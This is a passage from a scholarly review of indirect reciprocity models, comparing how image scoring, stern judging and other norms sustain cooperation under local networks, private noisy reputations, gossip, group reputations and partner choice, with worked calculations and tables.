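Since knowledge changes over a generation, a single condition such as q > c/b no longer applies, so Mohtashemi and Mui derive one from averages over the whole generation for a population of discriminators and defectors. Discriminators do better than defectors if the benefit of the extra help they receive exceeds the cost of the help they give. If discriminators help in 80% of their turns as donor, and are 30 percentage points more likely than defectors to receive help, then 0.3b must exceed 0.8c, which means the benefit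 must be more than about 2.7 times the cost. The 80% includes help that discriminators give to defectors they have not recognised yet.

These results show that more news is better, but not that local news is better. If the initial group grew to include the whole population, every agent could ask every other. Partners meet at random here, so an agent's acquaintances are no more likely than anyone else to be its next recipients, and keeping news among them has no advantage. Keeping news local did help in Neumann's model, because agents played with the same neighbours who passed on the news. Local news is therefore useful to the extent that it reaches an agent's future partners.

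Mohtashemi and Mui also assume that agents trust all their acquaintances equally. A donor who refuses to help becomes an acquaintance of the recipient just as a helpful donor does, and the recipient will later rely on the donor's reports. Mohtashemi and Mui suggest weighting links by trust but leave this to later work.

### Knowing more people with age

In this model, agents also know more of the population later in life. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, kept this feature but dropped the network. Agents enter the population at different times, and an agent in the nth round of its life knows its recipient's score with probability qₙ. They examined whether a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can keep defectors out under image scoring when agents sometimes fail to help by mistake.

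If the probability of knowing another player's score is the same at every age, cooperation cannot last. Whenever discriminators and unconditional helpers earn the same payoff, defectors earn it too, and random changes eventually let defectors take over. This holds whether lifetimes are fixed or random, and whether discriminators trust strangers or refuse to help them.

If knowledge grows with age, discriminators refuse more often late in life. A late refusal may harm them little, because fewer rounds remain for others to withhold help. Discriminators therefore do better than before relative to unconditional helpers, and their share in the mixture rises above the level at which defectors do as well as the other two strategies.

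In Brandt and Sigmund's notation, r is the probability that intended help succeeds, and s is the average over rounds of qₙ₋₁, the probability that a discriminator knew its recipient one round earlier. The mixture settles where the share of discriminators is c/(brs). Suppose every agent lives for ten rounds, b is five times c, and 1% of intended help fails. If knowledge rises steadily from 10% in the first round to 100% in the last, the mixture contains 45% discriminators, and defectors can invade only if their share falls below 41%. If knowledge is instead constant at its average of 55%, the discriminators' share and the threshold for invasion are both 41%, so the mixture has no protection against defectors.

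Growing knowledge protects the mixture only if older agents can expect fewer further rounds than younger ones, which is true of people but not of many simulated populations. In Nowak and Sigmund's original model, for example, the chance of living another round is the same at every age. An act of help then has the same expected return in every round, so a late refusal forfeits as much as an early one. With such lifetimes, Brandt and Sigmund's payoff formulas make the two shares exactly equal again, however quickly knowledge grows. Even in the example above, the margin is only four percentage points, which chance could easily erase in a small population.

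Brandt and Sigmund also consider the reverse case, in which an agent's social circle shrinks with age and discriminators refuse strangers. This too can produce a stable mixture. They note that in both cases people should become more tight-fisted as they get older.

### Asking the partner's neighbours

Podder and colleagues made hearing and copying each either local or global, testing all four combinations, but always drew partners from the whole population. One leading-eight norm at a time competed with unconditional defectors, mostly on random graphs. A new defector appeared about once every ten time-steps, and the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost.

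With local reputations, an agent about to play asks one randomly chosen neighbour of its partner about the partner. That neighbour witnesses each of the partner's actions with probability δ and misinterprets what it sees with probability ν. If it missed the latest action, it reports its older opinion. Agents do not use their own past experience with a partner, so direct reciprocity cannot contribute to the result.

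When neighbours saw everything and made no mistakes, all eight norms maintained high cooperation in all four combinations. Local reputations were then about as good as public ones, because a complete stranger could always consult somebody who knew the partner. In the model by Podder and colleagues, information is kept locally but is accessible to everyone. Information is also local in Mohtashemi and Mui's model, but donors have to ask their own acquaintances, who may never have heard of the recipient.

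The share of actions that neighbours witness matters much more:

- Below about 0.3, there was generally almost no cooperation.
- Between 0.3 and 0.4, norms in groups I and III sustained cooperation, but those in group II did not.
- Above 0.4, all three groups did well, and additional witnesses made little difference.

On average, a neighbour that witnesses 30% of actions has missed the last 2.3, and one that witnesses 40% has missed the last 1.5. With the same benefit but random matching and image scoring, donors would need to know at least half of their recipients' reputations. The threshold here is lower, probably because an old opinion of an unconditional defector is usually still correct. The comparison is only rough because the two thresholds are for different norms.

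### Why it hurts to reward refusals between bad agents

Group II norms were the most vulnerable throughout, because they let defectors restore their reputations by refusing to help one another. A simple calculation shows how the damage depends on the number of defectors.

Suppose reputations are public, nobody makes mistakes, and defectors make up a share d of the population. Agents who follow a group II norm are always good. A defector becomes good if its last partner was bad, and only other defectors can be bad. If G is the share of defectors in good standing, then G = d(1 − G), so G = d/(1 + d). The table gives the resulting payoffs per encounter for b = 2 and c = 1.

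| Defectors in the population | Defectors in good standing | Payoff of norm followers | Payoff of defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 29% | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 38% | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Defectors win if their share exceeds 1 − c/b, which is one half here. In the simulations, group II norms began to lose dominance when defectors made up 25% of the initial population under global copying and 40% under local copying. The simulated thresholds may be lower partly because agents start with random reputations, so many norm followers initially have bad ones.

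Under group I and III norms, a defector that has lost its good reputation cannot regain it by refusing to help another bad agent. Without errors, defectors therefore soon stop receiving help, however many there are. In the simulations, both groups maintained cooperation even when defectors made up a large majority at the start.

The difference between groups I and III appears only when agents make mistakes or lack information. Under a group I norm, an agent that has lost its good reputation by accident will try to regain it by helping another bad agent. If the recipient is a defector, it gets the benefit and gives nothing back. Under a group III norm, a bad agent can recover only by helping a good one, so a defector cannot exploit its attempt to recover. With local reputations and local copying, group III norms worked with the fewest witnesses, followed by group I and then group II.

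### Did local copying really help?

Podder and colleagues conclude that local copying generally supports cooperation better than global copying. Under local copying, cooperation persisted with more initial defectors and faster strategy change, and it remained stable in populations of up to 800 agents, the largest size they tested systematically. Under global copying, cooperation declined as the population grew.

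Their explanation is that a successful defector attracts fewer imitators if only its neighbours can see its payoff. On denser networks more agents can see it, and cooperation under local copying did decline with density. Partners are random, so an agent whose neighbours share its strategy is no more likely than anyone else to play with them. The benefit therefore cannot come from helpers meeting other helpers, as it does in the donation game on a lattice.

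Whether local or global copying did better also depended on the norm. When neighbours witnessed only 5% to 25% of actions, local copying increased cooperation under group III norms by up to 40%, although cooperation generally collapsed below δ = 0.3. For groups I and II, global copying did better when witnesses were scarce. At δ = 0.3, defectors completely replaced group II norms under local copying, while 25% to 35% cooperation survived under global copying.

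The comparison has a more basic problem, because the two copying rules differ in more than reach. Under the local rule, an agent looks for the single highest total payoff among its neighbours in that round and adopts that neighbour's strategy with probability α. The size of the difference in payoffs doesn't matter. Under the global rule, an agent compares the average payoffs of the two strategies and switches to the better one with probability

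α × |u(A) − u(B)| / (u(A) + u(B)),

where u(A) and u(B) are the two averages, with negative values counted as zero.

If the averages are 1.0 and 0.9, this is only 5% of α, so with α = 0.1 an agent under the global rule would switch with a probability of about 0.5% per time-step. An agent under the local rule would switch with a probability of 10% whenever its most successful neighbour had the other strategy, even if that neighbour was only slightly ahead. The same α therefore produces very different speeds of change. Agents under the local rule can also copy one lucky individual, because the rule doesn't compare averages as the global rule does.

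These differences do not all favour the local rule, so they may have hidden some of its advantage as well as created some of it. A cleaner test would use the same copying rule in both versions. For example, an agent could copy the best of its four neighbours in one version and the best of four randomly chosen agents in the other.

### When neighbours keep meeting each other

A network that restricts who meets whom also makes the same pairs meet repeatedly. In the model by Sasaki and colleagues, neighbours on the sparsest rings meet so often that they could sustain cooperation through direct reciprocity, without knowing how their partners had treated others.

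In *Direct Reciprocity on Graphs* (2007), Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak worked out what direct reciprocity achieves on a network. Reciprocators, who help each neighbour at first and continue only as long as that neighbour helps them, compete with unconditional defectors. After each round, the same two agents play again with probability w, so they meet 1/(1 − w) times on average. In a well-mixed population, established reciprocators can keep defectors out if w exceeds c/b.

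As with unconditional helpers, the effect of the network depends on how strategies spread. The table applies their method to agents who have four neighbours and play an average of two rounds with each (w = 0.5).

| Population and copying rule | Benefit needed to keep defectors out | Benefit needed for a single reciprocator to be favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 2c | 4c |
| Network, comparison with one neighbour | 2.3c | 3.4c |
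| Network, death–birth | 1.6c | 2.0c |

The ring model's update rule is comparison with one neighbour. Under this rule, the network makes it harder for established reciprocators to resist defectors but easier for a new reciprocator to spread. Ohtsuki and Nowak explain that the network here favours whichever strategy would win from an equal start in a well-mixed population. Under death–birth updating, the network helps reciprocators both resist defectors and spread. Under either rule, reciprocators can do better than defectors at any share of the population if the benefit is large enough. This is impossible in a well-mixed population, because a lone reciprocator always loses to the defectors around it.

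These thresholds hold the number of meetings constant. On the ring, having fewer neighbours also means more meetings with each, and this has a much larger effect. For comparison with one neighbour, the thresholds are

b/c > (k − w)/(w(k − 1)) to keep defectors out, and

b/c > ((3 − 2w)k + w)/((k + 1)w) for a single reciprocator to be favoured.

An agent on the ring acts 50 times per generation, or 50/k times towards each neighbour, which corresponds to w = 1 − k/50. The next table uses this value of w. It also estimates how many acts of help, out of a maximum of 50, a lone defector would get in a generation if each neighbour helped until the defector had refused to help that neighbour.

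| Neighbours k | Acts towards each neighbour | Help a lone defector gets | Benefit needed to keep defectors out | Benefit needed for a reciprocator to be favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 4 | 1.1c | 1.2c |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.3c | 1.7c |
| 25 | 2 | 22 | 2.0c | 3.9c |
| 64 | 0.8 | 35 | not possible | not possible |
| 399 | 0.1 | 47 | not possible | not possible |

The thresholds are only a guide, because Ohtsuki and Nowak assume weak selection, a random number of rounds and a network with few closed triangles. Still, it is fairly clear that public reputations make more difference when players have more neighbours. With public reputations, a lone defector gets about one act of help however many neighbours it has, since everyone learns of its first refusal. If it has four neighbours, they give only about three fewer acts of help in total than if they relied on their own memories. If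 it has 64, they give 34 fewer.

The high cooperation under simple standing on the sparsest rings is therefore much weaker evidence that reputation matters than the peak in cooperation under image scoring at about 64 neighbours. On a sparse ring, agents with good memories could probably have cooperated at high rates without reputations.

Repeated encounters on a sparse ring make direct reciprocity possible, but the discriminators there do not use it. They keep no separate record of how each neighbour treated them. They respond to a neighbour's reputation, which under image scoring depends on its latest action towards anyone. With four neighbours, that action was directed at the discriminator itself only a quarter of the time. A discriminator using image scoring will refuse a neighbour that has just refused a defector, even if that neighbour has helped it a dozen times before.

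This may help explain why image scoring did not do best on the sparsest rings, where direct reciprocity would be easiest. To measure what reputation adds there, we would need to compare discriminators with agents that remember only their own encounters.

### An experiment that would separate the effects

There are eight ways to combine local and global meeting, hearing and copying, and the models discussed so far cover seven of them.

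| Who meets | Who hears | Who is copied | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone | everyone | anyone | Nowak and Sigmund, with public scores |
| anyone | local | anyone | Mohtashemi and Mui; Podder and colleagues |
| anyone | everyone | neighbours | Podder and colleagues |
| anyone | local | neighbours | Podder and colleagues |
| neighbours | everyone | neighbours | Sasaki and colleagues; Xia and colleagues |
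| neighbours | local | anyone | Neumann |
| neighbours | local | neighbours | Righi and Takács |
| neighbours | everyone | anyone | none |

The missing combination would show the effect of local meeting alone. Comparing the other rows is of limited use because the models also differ in their norms, payoffs and ways of copying. For example, Neumann's variant with inherited networks made copying more local but also changed how strategies reproduce.

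A single simulation could cover all eight. It would place the same 400 agents on three networks, one for meeting, one for hearing and one for copying, and each network could be a ring with ten neighbours per agent. In the fully local version, all three networks would be identical. The experimenter could then shuffle the agents' positions on one network, which would give each agent different neighbours there from those on the other two. The number of neighbours, the clustering and the path lengths would stay the same.

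- Shuffling the copying network would show how much cooperation depends on agents playing with others who share their strategy.
- Shuffling the hearing network would show how much it depends on news reaching an agent's future partners.
- Shuffling the meeting network once would separate it from both of the others but leave the repeated encounters in place. Shuffling it again after every period would remove the repeated encounters as well.

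In the missing combination, everyone would hear everything and agents could copy anyone. Comparing a fixed meeting network with one that changes every period would then show the effect of having the same few partners, separate from the effects of local news and clusters of similar strategies.

Two further versions would separate direct from indirect reciprocity. In one, discriminators would ignore how their partner had treated them, as in the model by Podder and colleagues. In the other, they would consider only how their partner had treated them. If cooperation on a sparse ring survived equally well in both, either kind of reciprocity alone would be enough to explain it.

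The hearing network should initially determine only whether a donor can look up the recipient's reputation, not what that reputation is. Otherwise, agents who hear different news would also disagree about who is good, and the experiment would mix the effect of missing information with that of conflicting opinions. A donor that cannot look up the reputation could help by default.

The benefit also needs to be fairly small, because simple standing keeps cooperation near its maximum at almost every degree when conditions are favourable, and differences between the versions would be hard to see. Each version should start once with mostly discriminators and once with mostly defectors, because a restriction that helps cooperation start may do little to maintain it. The runs must be long. Avin and Dayan-Rosenman found that more clustered populations take longer to settle, so a short run could make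 a clustered network look worse than it is.

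## What happens when neighbours disagree about who is good?

On the ring, stern judging failed when every agent kept its own list of reputations, because a single mistake can make agents disagree about who is good. With three agents, for example, it can leave two of them with opposite views of everyone.

### From one mistake to opposite views

Suppose A, B and C all use stern judging, watch every encounter and start with good opinions of one another. C helps B, but A misreads this as a refusal, the only mistake anyone makes, and now thinks C is bad.

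| Event | A's opinion of A, B and C | B's and C's opinion of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A misreads C's action | good, good, bad | good, good, good |
| A refuses to help C | good, good, bad | bad, good, good |
| B refuses to help A | good, bad, bad | bad, good, good |

A refuses to help C because it thinks C is bad, and considers the refusal justified. B and C think C is good, so they condemn A. When B then refuses to help A, B and C approve, but A thinks B has wronged a good agent. A and B now disagree about everyone, including themselves. This disagreement will last, because every later action looks right to one side and wrong to the other.

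The mistake could also have disappeared. If C had been the next donor, it would have helped A or B, and A would have changed its mind about C. Under stern judging, two observers agree about a donor exactly when they agree about the recipient, so each encounter copies their agreement or disagreement from the recipient to the donor. In a population of N agents, a single mistake has a 1/N chance of spreading until the mistaken agent disagrees with the others about everyone, and otherwise it dies out.

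The chance that a mistake does not die out is one in three for three agents and only 2% for 50. But among 50 agents, mistakes that do die out last about 175 encounters on average. If all 50 agents watch every encounter and each misreads 5% of them, they make more than 400 new mistakes in that time.

We can also calculate where this ends. Two observers with 5% errors are both right or both wrong about an encounter with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If x is the probability that they agree about a random agent, then in the long run

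x = 0.905x + 0.095(1 − x),

so x = 0.5. Their opinions agree no more often than coin tosses would. A lower error rate slows the decline but leads to the same result.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, calculated what share of a population of discriminators considers a given agent good. Under stern judging, the share is about half. Observers agree much more under image scoring. With 10% assessment errors, about 90% of them approve of an agent that has just helped, and about 10% approve of one that has just refused. Image scoring has other problems, but disagreement does not build up under it.

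### The leading eight with private opinions

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight norms under these conditions. The donor and recipient always learned what the donor did, and each other agent learned it with probability 0.9. Each agent misread 5% of the actions it learned about. Partners met at random.

The researchers first kept strategies fixed in a population of 90, with equal numbers of norm followers, unconditional helpers and defectors. They then let the three strategies compete in a population of 50, with b = 5, c = 1 and rare mutations. The middle columns of the table give the share of each type that norm followers considered good. The last column shows how often the population followed the norm in the second experiment.

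| Norm | Fellow followers | Unconditional helpers | Defectors | Time spent at the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | 88% | 97% | 8% | 30% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | 57% | 63% | 10% | 89% |
| L3 (simple standing) | 90% | 96% | 31% | under 1% |
| L4 | 87% | 95% | 31% | under 1% |
| L5 | 65% | 70% | 42% | under 1% |
| L6 (stern judging) | 50% | 51% | 50% | under 1% |
| L7 (staying) | 86% | 95% | 5% | 24% |
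| L8 (judging) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

L3 to L6, the four norms in group II, almost never persisted. Under these norms, defectors become good by refusing to help one another. L8 persisted half the time but produced no cooperation. Under L8, a bad agent can become good again only by helping someone good, and agents who followed this norm eventually thought everyone was bad.

L2 followers judged 43% of each other to be bad, even though L2 appears to have done best. Even when agents observed every action, a population of only L2 followers cooperated in fewer than 70% of encounters once the error rate exceeded 5%. A mutant that differed from L2 in a single judgement could also invade when the benefit was between about 1.5 and 5 times the cost. L2's 89% therefore depends partly on the small number of competitors in the experiment.

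In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han searched more widely for rules that are stable under private assessment. They found many when agents made no errors, but none when agents did make errors.

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tests two forms of forgiveness and finds that neither helps much, although occasional forgiveness repairs mistakes well in direct reciprocity. Cooperation fell when observers sometimes judged a donor good who was bad under the norm, because each observer forgave different donors and so created new disagreements. The second form, in which donors sometimes help recipients they consider bad, caused fewer disagreements than the first. But it also gave help to defectors, and L7 was the only norm that benefited, and only slightly.

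Finer reputations worked much better. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, agents keep scores from −5 to +5 and treat those above a threshold as good. A misread action changes a score by one point, which usually isn't enough to change whether an agent is judged good. When L1, L2 or L7 was available, populations followed it more than 80% of the time, and cooperation stayed near 85% even with 10% errors. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) obtained a similar benefit in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* by letting observers combine several actions by the same agent and tolerate some bad ones.

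### Missing news and conflicting news

When information is private, agents know less and disagree more. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, isolated the effect of knowing less by keeping all opinions public. Suppose the population learns of only half of all actions, and unobserved actions leave reputations unchanged. Helping is then half as likely to improve the donor's reputation, but the new reputation lasts twice as long. These effects cancel, so the conditions for cooperation do not change.

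If donors can look up the recipient's reputation only with probability q, and help when they can't, cooperation instead requires qb > c, as in Nowak and Sigmund's model.

When opinions are shared, missed actions are harmless because everyone misses the same ones. With private opinions, neighbours miss different actions, so gaps in their knowledge also make them disagree. The minimum share of witnesses that Podder and colleagues found necessary applies to this uneven information. Hilbe and colleagues expected networks to make the problem worse if agents can observe only their immediate neighbourhood.

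*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) connects models in which opinions are public with models in which they are private. It finds that the correlation between agents' opinions determines whether cooperation is stable. If opinions are statistically independent, no cooperative norm can be stable. A network can therefore help stabilize cooperation only if it makes the opinions of interacting agents more alike.

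### How disagreements become hostile camps

The example with A, B and C ended in two camps, with A on one side and B and C on the other. This is a general tendency of stern judging. If we write +1 for good and −1 for bad, and leave out errors, the rule becomes a multiplication:

observer's new opinion of donor = observer's opinion of recipient × donor's opinion of recipient.

An observer therefore approves of donors who share its opinion of the recipient. The psychologist Fritz Heider described the same logic in personal relationships, where the friend of a friend is a friend and so is the enemy of an enemy. If opinions throughout a population fit these rules, either everyone is on good terms or the population splits into two camps, whose members help their own side and refuse the other.

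In 2013, Koji Oishi and colleagues showed that certain norms split a fully connected population into camps. *Balanced-imbalanced transitions in indirect reciprocity dynamics on networks* (2021) examines whether this also happens when agents are not all linked. Under stern judging, opinions soon settled permanently on networks with very few or very many links, but kept changing at intermediate densities. This may be because a sparse network has few closed triangles in which opinions can conflict, while a dense one has enough overlapping triangles to force a consistent division. Settled opinions may still be hostile, so the network does not necessarily prevent camps.

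Other norms allow more than two mutually hostile groups. Suppose there are three, and an observer in the first sees a donor in the second refuse to help a recipient in the third. Under stern judging, the observer approves of the donor, which undermines the division into three. Under judging (L8), a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient remains bad, so all three groups can persist. *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance* (2025) links this norm to weak balance, the version of Heider's theory in which an enemy's enemy need not be a friend.

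Camps can also arise when agents gossip without following any of these assessment rules. In *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, Gross and De Dreu (2019) simulated agents who meet at random, adjust their relationships after each encounter, and ask others' opinions before deciding whether to cooperate. "Heider agents" listen to both friends and enemies, and count an enemy's dislike of someone as a recommendation, while "friend-focused agents" listen only to friends.

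In populations of 10 to 120 Heider agents, 93% of simulations ended with two hostile groups and 7% with a single cooperative one. Friend-focused agents formed many small communities that did not cooperate with each other. Adding a few Heider agents merged these communities into larger groups, increasing both polarisation in this sense and overall cooperation.

When strategies could evolve, the gains didn't last. Heider agents help the enemies of their enemies, so they help even a defector that everyone dislikes, because their enemies dislike it too. Heider agents multiplied until defectors could invade, and cooperation collapsed. Small communities of friend-focused agents then started the process again. Gross and De Dreu counted 6 of these cycles per 1,000 generations when agents could remember few relationships, and 24 when they could remember many.

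These agents polarised without a network separating them, so polarisation does not require local structure. But relationships in this model change through first-hand experience, and agents use gossip only to decide whom to help. The model therefore combines direct and indirect reciprocity, and its cycles are not a direct test of the leading eight.

### When a reputation belongs to a group

Agents who know little about outsiders may judge them by their group. This weakens the incentive to help outsiders. In a group of ten, a member who helps an outsider bears the whole cost, but all ten benefit from the group's better reputation. If outsiders judge only the group, the donor can expect about a tenth of the resulting help, so helping is worthwhile only if the benefit is more than ten times the cost. When the benefit is lower, groups can cooperate only if their members condemn one of their own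 for refusing to help a good outsider.

Naoki Masuda (2012) modelled this situation in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*. Agents keep individual reputations for members of their own group and a single reputation for each other group. Some norms stabilised cooperation only within groups, while others stabilised it both within and between them. When agents had to apply the same norm to insiders and outsiders, only full cooperation remained stable. Group reputations therefore allow favouritism when groups judge insiders and outsiders by different standards, but do not make it inevitable. Takács and colleagues also cite studies in which reputation scores no longer supported cooperation when they were assigned to groups instead of individuals.

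A related problem arises when an agent must treat everyone in a group the same way. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent calls a group good if it considers at least a fraction λ of the members good. Suppose two observers disagree about one member of a group of nine, so that one considers four members good and the other five. Both call the group good if λ is 0.1 and bad if λ is 0.9, but if λ is 0.5 they disagree about the whole group.

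In simulations with games of ten players, followers of L1 to L6 thought least well of one another at intermediate values of λ. Yet an intermediate threshold was best for cooperation when strategies evolved. Strict thresholds helped defectors. At λ = 0.9, followers of L3 to L6 considered more than 70% of defectors good, so agreement helps little if agents agree in misjudging defectors.

### Sharing opinions within a group

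If neighbours disagree because each keeps a private list of who is good, they could pool their opinions. *Evolution of norms for judging social behavior* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2023) examines a population divided into groups, each with its own shared opinions. When agents could not change groups, dividing information between groups tended to destabilise cooperation, unless agents interacted mostly with their own group.

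A calculation for stern judging suggests why. Suppose that each group agrees internally, that different groups agree no better than chance, and that a donor meets a good member of its own group. Helping earns the group's approval. Another group is equally likely to see the recipient as good or bad, so the donor has an even chance of approval there whether it helps or refuses, and only its own group gives it a reason to help. When a share w of its later encounters are with that group, the donor gains by helping if wb exceeds c.

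With four equal groups and random matching, w is about one quarter, so the benefit must exceed 4c. If 80% of encounters are within the group, the benefit need only exceed 1.25c. Like local news, shared local opinions therefore work well if the agents who share them are also the ones who meet.

Gossip is one possible source of the shared opinion. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (2024), Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin derive the minimum amount of gossip needed to stabilise cooperation. Agents gossip either by copying the opinions of random peers or by consulting a single source, and the two forms are mathematically equivalent once their parameters are converted.

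We can estimate the amounts for stern judging with the 5% errors used above. In the table, agents talk about a person after each action, before anyone next relies on that person's reputation. In each conversation, one agent adopts another's opinion. The last two columns give the number of conversations per agent about each person.

| Disagreements removed by gossip | Long-run disagreement | Agents considered good | Conversations in a group of 10 | Conversations in a group of 100 |
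|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 18% | 79% | 1.3 | 14 |
| 50% | 8% | 88% | 3.1 | 34 |
| 75% | 3% | 92% | 6.2 | 69 |

Even if gossip removes only half of the disagreements each time, it reduces long-run disagreement from 50% to 8%, because it stops old disagreements from building up. When agents gossip with random peers, the number of conversations needed to do this grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group. If 71% of agents instead consult the same source once, half the disagreements disappear in a group of any size, but everyone who consults the source also adopts its mistakes.

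Small neighbourhoods can therefore reach agreement easily. However, different neighbourhoods may reach different views of who is good, and gossip that stays inside each neighbourhood does not reconcile these views.

Group structure may still help cooperation evolve. Yohsuke Murase and Christian Hilbe (2024) let all third-order norms compete, instead of testing one at a time against helpers and defectors. Cooperation was hard to maintain in well-mixed populations but could emerge in populations divided into groups. Under the most successful norm, helping was always good, and refusing was bad unless a good donor refused a bad recipient. L1 has the same assessment rules, but it did only moderately well in the well-mixed simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. Group structure can affect both whose opinions matter and which strategies spread, so this result alone does not show that better agreement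 caused cooperation to emerge.

Even a single agent can have conflicting evidence about a neighbour, who may have a good public reputation but have recently refused to help within the neighbourhood. In the model of local and global reciprocity by Kawakatsu and colleagues, cooperation was highest when agents overlooked whichever piece was unfavourable. Forgiving bad behaviour within the neighbourhood generally mattered more than forgiving a bad public reputation.

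### Judging the recipient as well

In nearly all these models, an encounter changes only the donor's reputation. In August 2026, Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues published *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, in which observers also update their opinion of the recipient. According to Kobe University (2026), the most effective rule is recipient image scoring, in which observers consider a recipient good if it receives help and bad if it does not.

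Agents can learn one another's opinions without talking, by seeing whom others help. In a three-agent example, A wrongly thinks C is bad. If B then helps C, A sees this and changes its mind about C.

If agents judge donors by stern judging and recipients by recipient image scoring, again with 5% errors in each judgement, long-run disagreement falls from 50% to about 16%, and the share of agents considered good rises from 50% to about 78%. When two observers judge a donor, they may carry over an old disagreement about its partner. But each agent is a recipient as often as a donor, and observers form a new opinion of a recipient from what they have both just seen.

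Tham and colleagues searched more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable. All 61 included some updating of the recipient's reputation. They did much better than the leading eight did with private opinions, and they require neither gossip nor an institution.

The drawback is that agents can agree on something false. If A refuses C before B has a chance to help, B and C will also record C as bad, although C did nothing wrong. Tham points out that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion or bullying. On a network, the danger would probably be greatest for an agent whose few neighbours all watch one another, because they would all see the first refusal and nobody else could help the agent and restore its reputation.

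Earlier work also suggests that recipient updating does not guarantee cooperation. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) includes it in a general framework for identifying stable cooperative norms. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2024) varies how often observers update recipients relative to donors. Populations tended to evolve some recipient updating, which led either to stable cooperation or to a situation with two possible outcomes, one of which was the collapse of cooperation.

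### What an average cooperation rate can hide

Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, modelled agents who belong to a local group within a global one and can earn a reputation in either. In their model, local reputations could undermine global cooperation even when global cooperation offered higher payoffs.

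The usual measure of success is the cooperation rate, the share of encounters in which the donor helps, and it can completely miss disagreement about who is good. Suppose two equal camps always help their own members and never help outsiders. If 95% of encounters take place within camps, the cooperation rate is 95%. If the same agents met at random, with the same opinions and strategies, it would be about 50%. This matters especially on networks, because a network that keeps hostile agents apart raises the cooperation rate without making them less hostile.

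The problem remains under random matching if the camps differ in size. With camps of 90% and 10%, donors help in 82% of encounters. Members of the large camp receive help 90% of the time, and members of the small camp only 10%.

A modeller could detect this second case by comparing how much help each agent receives, but that would not reveal two equal camps, because everyone in them receives the same amount. The modeller needs a measure that covers every pair of agents to find equal camps, such as the global index that Santos and colleagues used.

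## Does choosing partners by reputation work better than having fixed neighbours?

Partner choice lets a discriminator choose someone else instead of refusing to help a bad neighbour, but many models leave it out. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), for example, agents learn when to help partners drawn uniformly at random.

### Refusing a bad partner and avoiding one

Suppose X has a bad reputation and Y is a discriminator. If X is Y's assigned recipient, refusing harms Y's own reputation under image scoring, which makes the rule unstable. If Y can choose its recipient, it can pass over X and help Z, who has a good reputation. X still gets nothing, but Y has helped someone and has no refusal on its record.

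This works only if observers ignore the choice of partner. If they can see that Y could have helped X but didn't, they may count that as a refusal.

Choosing whom to help is different from choosing a long-term partner. Roberts, Raihani and colleagues argue in *The benefits of being seen to help others* (2021) that researchers have often confused indirect reciprocity with "reputation-based partner choice". In the latter, observers pick a helpful agent for a partnership that benefits both sides, rather than giving something up to reward it.

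| | Assigned recipient | Chosen recipient | Chosen partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to an agent with a bad reputation | the donor refuses to help | donors help someone else | nobody offers a partnership |
| What others pay to reward a good reputation | c | c | nothing, because they gain too |
| Must the original help have benefited anyone? | yes | yes | no |

The last row differs because help can attract partners simply by showing what an agent is able or willing to do. If the partners then keep helping each other, Roberts and colleagues count this as direct reciprocity, even though the partnership began through reputation. They expect reputations to matter more for choosing partners than for one-off help, because people in large, fluid societies rarely know the reputation of someone they will meet only once. *Partner selection supports opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior*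 (Capraro, Giardini and colleagues, 2016) reports web-based experiments in which reputation turned would-be defectors into cooperators only when it was pivotal to partner selection.

### Donors who choose whom to help

Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, added partner choice to image scoring and left the donation game otherwise unchanged. The population has 100 groups of 100 agents. An agent's score is +1 if it helped the last time it was a donor, −1 if it refused, and 0 if it has not yet been a donor. Each agent's threshold for helping, t, ranges from −1 (always help) to 2 (never help). A donor that helps loses 1, and the recipient gains 2.

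A donor with a choice draws candidates at random from its group until it finds one with a positive score. If it rejects nearly the whole group, it must take the last candidate, and its threshold determines whether it helps. Strategies with higher payoffs leave more offspring, 90% of them within the same group. The table gives the average share of donors who helped over 10,000 generations.

| Assessment rule and group size | Assigned recipients | Chosen recipients |
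|---|---|---|
| Image scoring, groups of 100 | 52% | 96% |
| Standing, groups of 100 | 85% | 96% |
| Image scoring, groups of 10 | – | 95% |
| Image scoring, groups of 4 | – | 71% |

Partner choice helped most under image scoring. It helped less under standing, because standing already doesn't penalise justified refusals. With partner choice, image scoring did as well as standing, even though it is the simpler rule.

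Without partner choice, the average score of agents who received help was −0.13, so donors hardly discriminated. With partner choice, the average was 0.92. Direct reciprocity cannot explain the result, because cooperation stayed at 96% when each agent acted only about once as donor and once as recipient.

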